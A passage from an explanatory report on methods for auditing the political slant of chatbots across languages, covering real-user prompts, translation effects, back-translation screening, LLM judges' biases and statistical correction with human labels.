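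In most cases, about half or more of the texts were neutral, so the slant lies in the balance between positive and negative texts. The table gives this balance as the percentage of positive texts minus the percentage of negative ones, calculated from Lim and Röttger's figures.

| Model | China issues, in English | China issues, in Chinese | U.S. issues, in English | U.S. issues, in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
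| GPT-4o-mini (U.S.) | −22 | +13 | +12 | +19 |
| Llama-3.3 (U.S.) | −28 | −11 | +3 | +8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (China) | −18 | +23 | −6 | −14 |
| Qwen-3 (China) | −14 | +28 | −6 | −16 |

All four models, including the two American ones, wrote more favorably about China issues in Chinese. On U.S. issues, the Chinese models became more negative in Chinese, while the American models became slightly more positive. Lim and Röttger conclude that Chinese prompts favor China and disfavor the United States, but for the American models, the overall figures support only the claim about China.

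One reason may be that a text can be positive about a "U.S. issue" without being positive about the United States. The issues come from Chinese coverage, so they include China's panda diplomacy and the strengthening of ties between China and Russia in opposition to the United States. A text that welcomes those ties counts as positive on a U.S. issue. Results for individual issues are easier to interpret. On U.S. policy on Taiwan and U.S. involvement in the South China Sea, for example, models were more critical of the United States in Chinese.

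Taking the issues from the news also builds the concerns of each country's press into the audit. Many of the China issues are things that American journalists criticize, such as cyber-espionage and censorship, so negative texts about them are to be expected. This makes any single score hard to interpret on its own. Comparisons between languages or models are less affected, since all of them are tested on the same list. To cover 37 countries this way, auditors would need a large news archive for each country and researchers who could pick out its main issues.

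### Questions from real users

Researchers still choose which realistic writing requests to test, so Waight and colleagues repeated their China audit with prompts from the public. Their main source was WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations from people who got free access to ChatGPT models in return for sharing their chats.

The researchers first checked how often users asked about Chinese politics. Of 122,958 Chinese-language conversations, 21,557 contained a word such as "China" or "Xi Jinping". They read a random 1,003 of these and found that 98 opened with a prompt about Chinese politics. If the rest were similar, there would be about 2,100 such conversations, or 1.7% of the Chinese-language total.

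In 46 of the 98 conversations, users wanted the model to write a text, often for school or work. Only 29, or about 0.5% of all Chinese-language conversations, sought information or an opinion, for example on how to evaluate the former premier Li Keqiang. Questions like "Is China a democracy?", which make up much of the audit, are therefore rare in everyday use. But writing requests also expose users to a model's slant, and even a small percentage means a lot of conversations if a chatbot has many users.

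For the audit, the researchers took 822 WildChat prompts that mentioned Xi Jinping or the Chinese Communist Party and added 130 questions from Baidu Zhidao and Zhihu, two Chinese question-and-answer sites. They put each prompt to the models in Chinese and in English and had GPT-4o compare the answers, as in their earlier audit. Every model was more favorable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese, so the earlier result does not depend on the researchers' own questions.

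A referee for *Nature* doubted that WildChat users were typical. The users had found the service on Hugging Face, a website for AI developers, and had agreed to share their conversations. Some also used it heavily, and the 21,557 conversations with political keywords came from only 5,723 users. Questions from Zhidao and Zhihu help because they come from a different group of people, but the people who posted them were writing for human readers and might have asked a chatbot something else.

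Real prompts are also harder to control. Some express the user's own views, as in a WildChat message that accuses China's "public intellectuals" of misleading people. A chatbot may agree with such a message in both languages, which would hide a difference that a neutral question would reveal. The English versions are translations of what Chinese users wrote, so they don't show what English speakers would ask about China.

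This method is hard to extend to more languages because political questions are rare. If 1.7% of conversations in every language were about the country's politics, auditors would need nearly 8,000 conversations to find 135 usable prompts. They could collect that many in Chinese, but probably not in Turkmen or Icelandic.

### Preregistration and repeated sampling

Auditors who write their own questions could try many and keep those that give the expected result, perhaps without realizing it. To rule this out, researchers can preregister a study by publishing their questions and methods before they collect the data. Waight and colleagues preregistered the audit in which nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers about China. Readers can check that the researchers did not choose the 70 questions after seeing which ones produced slanted answers.

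Preregistered questions can still be an unfair sample of what could be asked. Researchers who expect a chatbot to be biased about China's legislature, for example, can preregister a long list of questions about it. So it also matters that the result held up with other questions. Waight and colleagues wrote a second, more standardized set for the version of the China audit that used language models as judges, and again found the Chinese answers more favorable. The 37-country audit reused those templates, which left the researchers less room to tailor the questions to the result they wanted.

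A chatbot can answer the same question differently each time because it normally picks each word partly at random. Auditors can ask repeatedly and average the answers, or reduce the randomness by lowering a setting called temperature. Guey and colleagues did both, setting the temperature to zero and asking each version of each question 64 times with randomly chosen opening and closing phrases. The answers were fairly stable, with a typical spread (standard deviation) of 0.38 points, compared with about 1.5 for answers chosen at random.

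Waight and colleagues asked each question once per language and relied on the number of questions to average out the noise. Lim and Röttger also collected one answer per prompt, at temperature zero, but they had 300 prompts for each issue in each language. Varying the prompts is probably a better use of a limited budget than repeating one question 300 times, because Amayuelas and colleagues found that most of the variation in models' political positions comes from differences in wording, which repeating the same question cannot reveal.

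Repeating questions can also make an audit look more precise than it is. Sixty-four answers to one question about Taiwan show reliably how a model answers that question, but they are not 64 independent pieces of evidence about how it answers questions on China in general. Guey and colleagues allow for this by averaging the repeats before running statistical tests, which reduces 19,712 answers to 308 data points. Those points still come from only seven pairs of statements, and more repeats would not show whether an eighth pair would give the same result.

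## Separating the effect of translation

Auditors who compare languages have to translate the question before the chatbot sees it, and later translate the answers so that a judge can compare them in one language. An error in either translation can produce a gap between languages that has nothing to do with the chatbot's politics, because it changes what the chatbot responds to or what the judge reads. In the 37-country audit, Waight and colleagues used GPT-4o for all the translation, including of its own answers.

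### When the translated question is a different question

Chinese has several words that could translate "autocracy" in the question "Is China an autocracy?" *Zhuanzhi* suggests arbitrary rule and is the usual word for the rule of China's emperors. *Ducai* suggests one person deciding alone. *Weiquan*, "authoritarian", is a milder term that scholars use. A chatbot could deny that China is *zhuanzhi*, since the last emperor abdicated in 1912, but agree that many political scientists call it *weiquan*.

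"Dictatorship" is even harder to translate. One Chinese word for it, *zhuanzheng*, appears in the first article of China's constitution, which describes the country as a "people's democratic dictatorship". A chatbot that applies the word to China in Chinese may therefore be repeating the official description, whereas calling China a dictatorship in English is a criticism.

In their China audit with language models as judges, Waight and colleagues used *zhuanzhi* for "autocracy" and *ducai zhuanzheng* for "dictatorship". Adding *ducai* makes the constitutional reading unlikely. They used *quanwei*, which reverses the two characters of *weiquan*, for "authoritarian". Some scholars also use *quanwei* to mean "authoritarian", but it ordinarily means "authority" or "authoritative", so a chatbot could agree that China has an authoritative government without criticizing it. Only two of the 144 questions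 about China contain the word, so it can't account for the overall result.

Machine translation can also reverse a sentence's meaning. *XNLIeu* (2024), which presents a Basque test set, gives an example in which "No, I live off campus" became "I don't live off campus". The same error in a question about whether a leader is bad would turn criticism into praise. *Assessing the Political Fairness of Multilingual LLMs* (2025) warns that such reversals can affect multilingual political surveys, and that machine translation can also be biased toward a particular party.

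### Checking the questions

The most obvious safeguard is to use professional translators, who corrected the Basque errors. But an audit of 37 countries would need translators for 37 languages, and two good translators can still choose different words for "autocracy". Auditors can find out how much such choices matter by getting a second, independent translation of the questions and rerunning the audit.

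*Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* compared the official Spanish and French versions of the Political Compass with new translations from DeepL, a machine translation service. In Spanish, the wording of 55 of the 62 statements differed. The official versions had produced 13 differences between languages in the models' scores that did not depend on a handful of statements, and 12 of these held up with the new translations. The exception was a leftward shift by Mistral Large on economic questions in Spanish, which shrank from 1.7 points to 1.2 and was no longer clearly different from zero. Six other differences that had been uncertain became clear. The choice of translation therefore mattered mainly for borderline results.

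Rewording the questions affected the results more. The researchers translated the English, Spanish and French versions into German and back, which changed the wording of most statements but roughly kept their meaning. With the official wording, GPT-3.5 had been 2.1 points further right on economics in Spanish than in English. After the rewording, that difference disappeared, and four of the five models were clearly further left in Spanish, compared with only one before.

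Part of the reason is that the English scores changed too. Four models moved between 0.9 and 2.5 points to the right on economics when given the reworded English statements, shifts as large as many of the gaps between languages. Any comparison of English with Spanish is therefore partly a comparison of one English wording with one Spanish wording.

Asking many questions averages out some translation quirks, but questions built from the same template can share a quirk. For example, if GPT-4o translated "trustworthy" poorly into Georgian, the 37-country audit probably repeated the poor wording in its questions about all 12 institutions, which make up about 9% of the Georgian questions.

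Bilingual reviewers can also read the two versions side by side. In the Political Compass study, reviewers did this before anyone looked at the models' responses, and they flagged ten statements whose meaning had changed in Spanish. Leaving out those statements did not reverse any of the clear differences between the Spanish and English responses.

Auditors often rely on back-translation for languages that nobody on the team can read. They translate a question into the target language, translate the result back into English, and compare the two English versions. If "Are the courts corrupt?" comes back as "Are the courts broken?", at least one of the translations changed the meaning.

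With thousands of questions, auditors need a program to make the comparison. The simplest scores count the words that the two English versions share. Others estimate whether the versions mean the same thing. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) used both kinds to check its scenarios. Zulu had noticeably less word overlap than the other languages, but its similarity in meaning was still fairly high. The Zulu scenarios may have come back with harmless synonyms, or the meaning score may have missed changes in meaning, and the scores alone can't show which.

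### The screen in the 37-country audit

Waight and colleagues used back-translation to decide which languages to include. GPT-4o translated 108 English questions into each candidate language and back. Of these, 15 were about countries, 84 about institutions and 9 about leaders. The test had as many country and institution questions as the study asks about each country, plus one question for each leader template, so it covered nearly the full range of wordings.

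The researchers then scored each pair of English versions with Sentence-BERT, a program that turns a sentence into a long list of numbers called an embedding. Sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. If **a** is the list for the original question and **b** the list for its back-translation, the score is

cosine similarity = (**a** · **b**) ÷ (‖**a**‖ × ‖**b**‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results. The bottom divides by the lengths of the lists, so only their direction counts. Identical sentences score 1, and unrelated ones score near 0. The researchers excluded countries whose languages GPT-4o handled less reliably, but don't report the cut-off or name the languages that fell below it.

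This screen catches garbled translations well but often misses changes in tone. If GPT-4o translated "dictatorship" as *zhuanzheng* and then back as "dictatorship", the question would score a perfect 1, even though a Chinese reader could take *zhuanzheng* as a reference to the constitution. Using the same model in both directions makes such misses more likely, because the model can consistently pair the same two words even if they have different connotations.

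Similarity scores can also miss a change in meaning that survives back-translation. "Are the courts fair?" and "Are the courts adequate?" have the same topic and most of the same words, so their embeddings are likely to be close. *Sentiment-Aware Measure (SAM) for Evaluating Sentiment Transfer by Machine Translation Systems* (Saadany, 2021) tested whether standard quality scores detect mistranslated sentiment, especially when it is the only error. Adding a separate measure of sentiment brought some of those scores significantly closer to human judgments. An auditor could add a similar measure to a back-translation screen.

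Excluding languages also changes which countries the audit covers. The 37 languages don't include Burmese, Khmer or Amharic, which are spoken mostly in Myanmar, Cambodia and Ethiopia, where the press is far from free. Waight and colleagues don't explain these absences, but a translation screen tends to remove languages with little text online. They also suggest that a government's influence on a model is strongest where the country's language is scarce in the training data. If so, the screen may remove some of the countries where the effect is largest. The screen is still a reasonable choice, because keeping those countries would have meant asking badly translated questions, but it limits the result to countries whose languages GPT-4o handles well.

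Among the languages that passed, GPT-4o probably translates Turkmen and Tajik less well than Swedish and Danish. Translation errors can distort the correlation with press freedom only if they are related to press freedom. They may be, since Turkmenistan and Tajikistan are in the group with the least press freedom, and Sweden and Denmark are in the group with the most. But the least free group also includes India, Turkey and Vietnam, whose languages have plenty of text online. Plotting each language's similarity score against its country's press freedom would show whether the two are related.

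The placebo questions about the United States and China provide some evidence that translation alone did not cause the pattern. GPT-4o translated them into the same 37 languages, and they generally did not produce it.

### Hiding which answer is the original

Once the chatbot has answered, the auditors have to compare a Thai text with an English one. They could give both to a judge who reads both languages, but the judge would then know which answer came from the Thai question. Language models have a further weakness as judges, since *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) found that when comparing two options in different languages, they tend to favor the one in the more widely used language.

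Waight and colleagues avoided this by translating in both directions. For each question, GPT-4o translated the Thai answer into English and the English answer into Thai, producing one pair entirely in English and one entirely in Thai. The judge compared the answers in each pair without being told which was the original, and the researchers averaged the two results for the published figures. For 4,941 questions and four models, this came to 39,528 judgments. In the earlier study with human judges, the researchers instead chose at random whether to display each pair in Chinese or English.

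One answer in every pair is still a translation, and a judge might notice. Translated text tends to have stiff phrasing and word order carried over from the original, which linguists call translationese. *A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation* (2026) tested whether language models assign higher probability to human or machine translations. They mostly assigned it to the machine translations, even where the awkward wording was obvious. A sentence's probability doesn't measure how favorable it is to Sweden, but it could still influence a judge's rating of favorability.

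Using both displays helps with this problem, as some simple algebra shows. Let *p* be the favorability share if translation had no effect. Let *e* be the number of percentage points that an answer gains from translation into English, and *t* the number it gains from translation into the target language. In the English display, the target-language answer is the translated one, so the gain goes to that answer. In the target-language display, the gain goes to the English answer. The shares are then

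English display = *p* + *e*

target-language display = *p* − *t*

average = *p* + (*e* − *t*) ÷ 2

Suppose the true share is 60% and the judge favors translated text by 4 points in either language. The English display gives 64% and the target-language display gives 56%, but their average is still 60%. Auditors can also detect the bias from the 8-point gap between the displays.

Waight and colleagues checked for such a gap. Results for the two GPT models were very similar in both displays. Results for the two Claude models were somewhat weaker when the judge saw the answers in the target language, but the differences between countries with free and unfree media remained.

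The weaker Claude results have at least two possible explanations. Translation into English may have sharpened the differences between answers. Or Claude Opus, which judged the Claude models' answers, may read some of the 37 languages poorly and have guessed more often, which would pull the shares toward 50%. Comparing the displays can't distinguish between these explanations. Readers who trust only the target-language display should still expect a link with press freedom for Claude, but a weaker one.

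The two displays can agree closely even when translation affects the results. If translation into English makes an answer 4 points more favorable (*e* = 4) and translation into the target language makes it 4 points less favorable (*t* = −4), both displays give 64% when the true share is 60%. The check works when translation shifts favorability the same way in both directions, but fails when the shift depends on the direction. How likely that is depends on how translation changes tone.

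### What translation does to tone

*Machine Translation for Machines* (2019) notes that translation often fails to preserve sentiment, and *Is it Great or Terrible?* (2020) cites studies in which sentiment after automatic translation matched human labels only about 60% of the time. But translation systems have improved a great deal since then.

Comstock, Sharma and Belov (2025), in *Contextual effects of sentiment deployment in human and machine translation*, compared the original transcripts of Russian presidents' press conferences at international summits from 2000 to 2015 with the Kremlin's official English translations and with Google Translate's. They counted positive words, negative words and "epistemic" words, which express how sure a speaker is.

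The Russian originals used fewer emotive words than is normal for Russian, but both English versions used them about as often as is normal for English, so the originals' restraint was lost. Google Translate also used a narrower range of words, often repeating one common word where the Russian had several. The researchers found similar patterns in three classic Russian novels, where the difference between human and machine translation was statistically significant only for epistemic words.

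Words that express certainty or doubt matter in an audit because chatbots often hedge. When ChatGPT said in English that China is "not generally considered" a democracy, the word "generally" made the claim weaker. If a translator drops such a word or replaces it with a stronger one, the judge may see a larger difference between the answers than the chatbot produced.

The display check can also miss the drift toward the ordinary tone of the new language. If Thai is normally more reserved than English, translation into English would add warmth, and translation into Thai would remove it. The two displays would agree, but both would hide some of the difference in tone that users of the two languages see. The drift would more likely shrink a gap between answers than create one.

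Comstock and colleagues counted words in a small set of texts and did not ask anyone whether the translations were more favorable to Russia. They also used Google Translate, and language models may translate better. *Beyond Semantics* (2026) measured how well three small language models preserve emotions in translation. Results varied by emotion and model, but optimism and realization survived so well that a classifier sometimes identified them slightly more accurately after translation.

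The human rights audit comes closest to testing the effect of translation on scores. Its researchers had Gemma 3 rate answers on a five-point scale, once in the original language and once in English translation. The ratings were similar for languages with a lot of text online but differed more for languages with little. They suspect that translation lost some information, though Gemma may also have understood the originals less well. Either way, scoring answers from English translations seems safer for Italian or Japanese than for Turkmen.

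None of these studies measured whether GPT-4o's translations make a chatbot's answer more or less favorable to a government, but a fairly cheap experiment could. *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck* (2026) describes a test in which a judge compares a text with a back-translated version of nearly the same length, first in one order and then in the other. Auditors could pair each English answer with its own back-translation and ask which is more favorable to the country. Since both versions come from the same answer, choosing the back-translation clearly more or less than 50% of the time would show that translation had changed the tone, at least over the round trip out of English and back.

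Researchers could also use the back-translated English answers in the main comparison. The judge would then compare two machine-translated texts, so translationese would no longer reveal which answer was originally written in English. The comparison would still be uneven, because the English answer would have gone through one more round of translation than the other.

Some audits avoid the problem by scoring something that doesn't depend on tone. Steinert and Kazenwadel compared death tolls, and Guey and colleagues counted the names of inventors. Translation can still affect such questions but is unlikely to change a number or name in the answer.

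### What survey researchers mean by equivalence

Even a faultless translation may not make two scores comparable. In a 2004 survey study, the political scientist Gary King and colleagues reported that people in China rated their say in government higher than people in Mexico rated theirs, even though Mexico held competitive elections and China did not. The respondents had different ideas of what counts as "a lot of say".

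Measurement equivalence, also called measurement invariance, means that a question measures the same thing in the same way in every group. A common way to define it is with an equation for the score on a question:

score = *b* + *s* × position + noise

The position is what the researcher wants to measure, such as how favorably a respondent views the government. The baseline, *b*, is the score that a respondent with a neutral position would get. The sensitivity, *s*, is how much the score changes when the position does. Researchers can compare average scores between languages only if the same questions reflect the same position in each language and each question has the same sensitivity and baseline across languages. If *quanwei* sounds less critical than "authoritarian", for example, a question that uses these words has a different baseline in Chinese than in English.

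Chatbot audits have tested parts of this, mostly indirectly. The retranslated and reworded versions of the Political Compass show whether a result depends on the exact wording. In the 37-country audit, the leader questions gave weaker results than the others, so the questions may not all measure the same position.

The Political Compass study states that it did not run a full statistical test of equivalence, and Waight and colleagues did not run one either. Such a test estimates each question's baseline and sensitivity from many respondents' answers. The Political Compass study had five models and the 37-country audit had four, which is far too few if each model counts as one respondent.

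One result suggests that the Political Compass works differently across languages. The correlation between the models' economic and social scores was 0.23 in English but 0.93 in French, where a model's score on one scale closely predicted its score on the other. With only five models, the high French correlation could be largely due to GPT-3.5, which scored far from the others in French. Survey researchers would still want to explain the difference before comparing the English and French scores.

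The correlation with press freedom does not require the translations to be fully equivalent. A question can have a different baseline in each of 37 languages without creating a false correlation, as long as the baselines are unrelated to press freedom. But they may be related, because a government that controls the press can also change what political words mean, as with "democracy" in China.

King and colleagues dealt with their problem by having respondents rate both themselves and fictional people described in short passages. Everyone in a study read the same passages, so differences in those ratings showed differences in how respondents used the scale. After the researchers adjusted for these differences, the Chinese respondents reported less say than the Mexican ones.

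Auditors could adapt this method by describing an unnamed country, including how it chooses its leaders and treats its critics, and asking a chatbot in Chinese and English whether the country is an autocracy. Different answers would suggest that the two words for "autocracy" have different meanings to the model. If the answers matched for the unnamed country but differed for China, the difference would probably come from what the model has learned about China in each language rather than from the word for "autocracy".

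## Scoring the answers and counting refusals

Once both answers are in the same language, someone has to judge which is more favorable to the government. Waight and colleagues used research assistants in one audit and language models in the others, while a research center in a different project used experts on each country. These scorers differ in cost and in what their scores mean. Auditors must also decide how to handle refusals, which have no tone to score.

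### Coders without a codebook

The nine research assistants in the China audit had grown up in China, taken substantial coursework on Chinese politics, or both. For each pair of answers, they chose the one that reflected more positively on the leader, institution or country in the prompt. Waight and colleagues didn't give the assistants a codebook, the set of written rules that coders often follow, because they wanted them to draw on their general political knowledge.

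A referee for *Nature* asked about this, noting that the choice can be difficult when both answers are positive. But there is a good case for leaving out the rules. A codebook reflects its writers' idea of what counts as favorable, and the researchers expected the Chinese answers to be more favorable. If they had told coders to treat every mention of economic growth as praise, for example, that rule alone might have produced the result. Coders who know the country can also recognize official phrases that a short list of rules would miss.

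The drawback is that it is unclear exactly what the coders' 75.3% measures. One coder may have looked for warm language and another for the absence of criticism. The coders did not know which answer came from the Chinese prompt, so such individual differences would mostly add noise and pull the share toward 50%. An assumption shared by all nine coders would not average out.

Human coding is also slow. The coders made about 2,300 judgments on 261 prompts, all in Chinese or English. The 37-country audit needed 39,528 judgments, half of them on texts in 37 other languages.

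### Experts who score each answer

Experts can judge whether an answer is any good, which a comparison of two answers does not show. *Evaluating Free AI Chatbots on Civic and Human-Rights Topics* (Dragomir, Autheman and colleagues, 2026) tested the free versions of eight chatbots, including ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Grok, during 2025. It covered two sensitive topics for each of 15 countries, such as elections in Egypt and the caste system in India. The prompts were short and neutral, and were written in English and local languages.

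One group of experts wrote or checked a reference paragraph on each topic. A second group, who had not worked on those paragraphs, used them to score the chatbots' answers from 1 to 5 on neutrality, factuality, balance and tone.

The answers scored well on neutrality, where most countries averaged between 3.75 and 4.69, and less well on balance, where Peru averaged 3.38 and France and India 3.50. On Egypt's elections, most chatbots described the president's dominance and the military's role. They varied in how clearly they explained what makes the elections uncompetitive, such as disqualifying candidates and imprisoning challengers.

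A comparison between languages can miss an omission like that. If only the Arabic answer leaves out the jailed challengers, a judge will probably pick it as more favorable to Egypt. But if the English answer leaves them out too, the comparison shows no difference, and only someone who already knows about the challengers will notice the omission.

The scores are less precise than their two decimals suggest. Dragomir and colleagues sent hundreds of prompts per topic, but the country averages they report are all multiples of one sixteenth, allowing for rounding. Averaging 16 whole-number scores per country, one for each chatbot on each topic, would produce this pattern. If the averages were calculated this way, the difference in balance between Peru and France is a total of two points across 16 scores.

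Comparing countries is also risky because the experts specialized in particular regions or subjects. The United Kingdom averaged 4.69 on neutrality and Argentina 3.75, but the people scoring answers about Argentina may have been stricter. The researchers acknowledge that a different panel might have scored neutrality or balance differently.

The Media and Journalism Research Center's announcement of the results, *New MJRC Study Evaluates Free AI Chatbots on Civic and Human Rights*, mentions discrepancies between answers in English and other languages. But the researchers combined the scores for each country and topic, so the averages don't show how large the discrepancies were.

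### Relative and absolute scores

The experts gave absolute scores, rating each answer on its own. The favorability share is a relative score that records which of two answers is more favorable, but not by how much.

Suppose a perfect judge could rate each answer's tone toward a government from 0 to 100. Three chatbots each answer four questions in the target language and in English. The table shows the target-language rating minus the English rating for each pair of answers.

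| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Favorability share | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | 75% | +0.5 |
| Chatbot B | +40 | +40 | +40 | −1 | 75% | +29.75 |
| Chatbot C | +1 | +1 | +1 | −40 | 75% | −9.25 |

Users of chatbot A would hardly notice a difference between the languages, while chatbot B would describe the government very differently depending on the language they used. Chatbot C has the same share as the others, even though its answers are on average *less* favorable in the target language.

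Auditors use relative scores mainly because judges do not apply a scale from 0 to 100 consistently. Two judges may give the same answer a 60 and a 75, and one judge may become stricter over an afternoon. When a judge compares two answers, any strictness applies to both and cancels out. This is particularly useful in an audit of 37 countries, where an absolute score would have to mean the same thing for Sweden as for Turkmenistan.

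Relative scores can also miss how favorable a chatbot is when it is very favorable in both languages, as DeepSeek V4 Pro is toward China. Auditors can reduce these problems by collecting both relative and absolute scores. Waight and colleagues did this in an experiment with a small open model. They compared its answers before and after extra training on Chinese news, and also had GPT-4o rate separately whether each answer reflected positively on its subject. The two methods gave similar results. Rating each answer separately in the 37-country audit would show whether its shares reflect slight or large differences in tone.

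### The question for the LLM judge

In both the 37-country audit and the China audit that used LLM judges, the judge answered A or B to the question "Which response reflects more positively on COUNTRY NAME?", with the country's name filled in. GPT-4o judged the answers of the two GPT models, and Claude Opus judged those of the two Claude models. Each judge saw every pair of answers twice, once in each language.

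The human coders were asked a slightly different question, about the answer's attitude to the subject of the prompt. A judge asked about the country has to decide whether criticism of one leader reflects badly on the whole country. The results were still close. For GPT-3.5's answers about China, GPT-4o chose the Chinese one in 72.6% of cases, slightly less often than the human coders did, though the two audits used different sets of prompts.

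LLM judges have some known weaknesses. They can be sensitive to the order of the answers, for example by choosing whichever comes first. In the 2026 rerun of the 37-country audit, the researchers randomized the order to prevent this, according to the *Cross-National Audit* page of the companion website. If a judge picks the first answer regardless of content in a fraction *f* of pairs, then with random order

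observed share = (1 − *f*) × true share + *f* × 50

If the true share is 75% and *f* is 0.2, the observed share is 70% with randomized order. It would be 80% if the target-language answer always came first and 60% if it always came second. With randomized order, the judge's habit can therefore shrink a difference between languages but cannot create one.

Judges also tend to prefer longer answers, and randomizing their order doesn't correct this. If a chatbot writes three paragraphs in English but one in Tajik, the judge may rate the English answer as more positive because it contains more. Auditors can check for this by recalculating the share using only pairs in which both answers are of similar length.

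An A or a B also doesn't show how sure the judge was. GPT models assign a probability to each letter, so Waight and colleagues recalculated the GPT results by averaging these probabilities instead of counting letters. The results were very similar, which suggests that the pattern does not depend on forcing close calls into an A or a B. But a judge can be certain that one answer is very slightly warmer, so the probabilities don't measure the size of the difference in tone.

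### Do LLM judges agree with themselves across languages?

A model used to judge answers should give the same verdict on the same answer in any language. In *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Fu and Liu (2025) tested this with five models, 25 languages and five tasks, including summaries and math problems. They gave each model the same correct answers in several languages and asked whether each answer was correct, or how good it was from 1 to 5.

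They measured consistency with Fleiss' kappa, treating each language as a separate rater. Kappa compares the observed agreement with the agreement that would arise by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The average was about 0.3. For comparison, two research assistants in the *Nature* study who checked pairs of documents for copied text had a kappa of 0.66, calculated in a similar way.

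The figure of 0.3 overstates the disagreement, because nearly all the verdicts in some of the tests were "correct", which makes chance agreement very high. GPT-3.5, for example, accepted 97.7% of the answers to reading-comprehension questions. At that rate, the verdicts in two languages would agree about 95% of the time by chance, and a kappa of 0.14 corresponds to actual agreement of 96%. GPT-4o's highest kappa, 0.54 on summaries, corresponds to actual agreement of only about 79%.

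Even so, the low kappas show that a judge's mistakes depend heavily on the language. GPT-3.5's kappa of 0.14 implies that when it wrongly rejected an answer in one language, it usually accepted the same answer in another. The problem was worst in languages with little training text. When the open model Llama 3.3 judged answers to math problems, its verdicts in Telugu and English agreed barely more often than chance.

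Fu and Liu tested the same version of GPT-4o that judged answers in the 37-country audit, but on a different task. In their test it scored single answers for correctness, whereas in the audit it compared how favorable two answers in the same language were. If GPT-4o is harsher in Thai than in English, it is harsher toward both answers in a Thai comparison. Poor comprehension is more of a concern, because GPT-4o has to guess if it can't follow a Turkmen text. Guessing pulls the share toward 50%, so it would tend to hide a pro-government tilt in Turkmenistan rather than create one.

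Asking for a short explanation with each verdict made GPT-4o more consistent in all of Fu and Liu's comparisons. The majority vote of three open models was in most cases more consistent than the least consistent of the three, but it did not always beat the most consistent one. On the reading-comprehension questions, the majority vote had a kappa of 0.32 for yes-or-no verdicts, while Qwen-2.5 alone had 0.36.

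Few researchers check their LLM judges in the languages where errors are most likely. The survey *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (July 2026) reviewed 33 papers that used LLM judges in multilingual work. Of these, 23 compared the judge with human labels or known correct answers in at least one language, but sometimes only in English. One team built an LLM judge to score dialogue in five languages but compared it with human ratings only in English. The survey also describes a study in nine languages in which GPT-4 gave higher scores than people did when they disagreed, especially in languages with little training text or non-Latin scripts.

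### Judges that favor their own family

Fifteen of the 33 papers used only judges from one model family, such as GPT. This can be a problem because judges tend to score answers from their own family higher. *Play Favorites* (2025) estimated this effect statistically and found it for GPT and Claude judges, which gave higher scores to other models in their families, but not for Llama and Mistral judges.

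Hiding the names of the models does little to reduce their bias toward their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), language models ranked answers to medical questions, including their own. Every model ranked its own answer more favorably than outside judges did, and hiding who wrote each answer removed only about 8% of the bias. The models seem to favor the kind of text they produce, whether or not it is labeled as theirs.

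A judge can also score its own family's answers higher because they really are better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) discusses earlier work showing that a simple comparison of scores can confuse this difference in quality with bias. Comparing different judges' verdicts on the same answer, as the medical study did, avoids much of this problem.

In the 37-country audit, both answers in a pair come from the same chatbot, so a judge that favors its own model family has no obvious reason to prefer either. But for the Claude models, the English display shows the answer to the English prompt in Claude's own words and the other answer in GPT-4o's translation, so a Claude judge might prefer the text that sounds more like Claude. This difference doesn't arise for GPT-4o's answers, because GPT-4o wrote both the original and the translation.

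Waight and colleagues tested whether the choice of judge mattered by having GPT-4o judge the Claude answers again. The results were very similar to those from Claude Opus, so a preference for Claude's own wording can't explain the pattern. But the swap cannot reveal an error that both judges share, such as rating an answer as favorable to a government because its prose is cautious and formal.

Family preference matters more when auditors compare chatbots with one another, since one answer may come from the judge's family and the other from a competitor. A panel of judges from different companies reduces this risk. In the 2026 rerun, six judges, including models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and xAI, scored most of the new models, and the researchers averaged the results. The researchers used only OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B to judge DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3, so a small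 score difference between either of these and another model, such as GPT-5.5, could come from the judges rather than the chatbots.

### Correcting the judge with human labels

Even a judge that is right 95% of the time can create a false pattern if its errors all favor the same side. Suppose its mistakes all favor the target-language answer and occur mostly in countries with an unfree press. The audit would then show a false link between press freedom and the scores.

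Waight and colleagues used a method called design-based supervised learning, developed by Egami and colleagues, to correct for judge errors in their China audit. In simplified form, it works like this:

1. The LLM judge labels every pair.
2. The researchers draw a random sample of pairs, with a known chance of selection for each.
3. People label the sampled pairs without relying on the judge's verdict.
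4. The researchers measure how far the judge's labels differ from the human ones in the sample, and adjust the full result by that amount.

For example, suppose the judge picks the target-language answer in 700 of 1,000 pairs, or 70%. Human coders then label 200 of those pairs, chosen at random. In this sample, the judge picked the target-language answer 140 times (70%) and the coders picked it 128 times (64%). The judge's share is therefore 6 percentage points too high in the sample, and subtracting that from its share for all 1,000 pairs gives a corrected share of 64%.

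If some pairs are more likely than others to enter the sample, each sampled pair counts in proportion to how many pairs it represents. The corrected label for a pair is

corrected label = judge's label + (human label − judge's label) ÷ chance of selection

where a label is 1 for the target-language answer and 0 for the English one. For pairs outside the sample, the judge's label stays as it is. The average of the corrected labels is the corrected share. A corrected label for a single pair can be an odd number such as −4, but the errors cancel out on average, even if the judge is poor.

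The researchers could also ignore the judge and use only the 200 human labels, which give the same 64% in this example, but combining the two is more precise. If the judge and the human coders disagreed on 28 of the 200 pairs, the corrected share has a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points, compared with 6.7 for the human labels alone. A more accurate judge would reduce the margin further.

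In the China audit, three research assistants labeled each sampled pair, and Waight and colleagues took the majority vote as the correct answer. The corrected estimates and their margins of error were largely the same as the uncorrected ones. So the judge's errors had little effect on the finding that models are more favorable to China in Chinese, at least if the research assistants' labels were sound.

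The researchers did this for the China audit but not for the 37-country one, where a judge might make different errors in Georgian or Urdu than in Chinese. Having three people judge 200 pairs for each country would take 22,200 judgments. A smaller check would sample only the freest and least free countries and show people the English displays. These raters would need to know the country's politics but not its language. This would test the most important possibility, that the judge makes different errors in the two groups.

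### Refusals as a result in their own right

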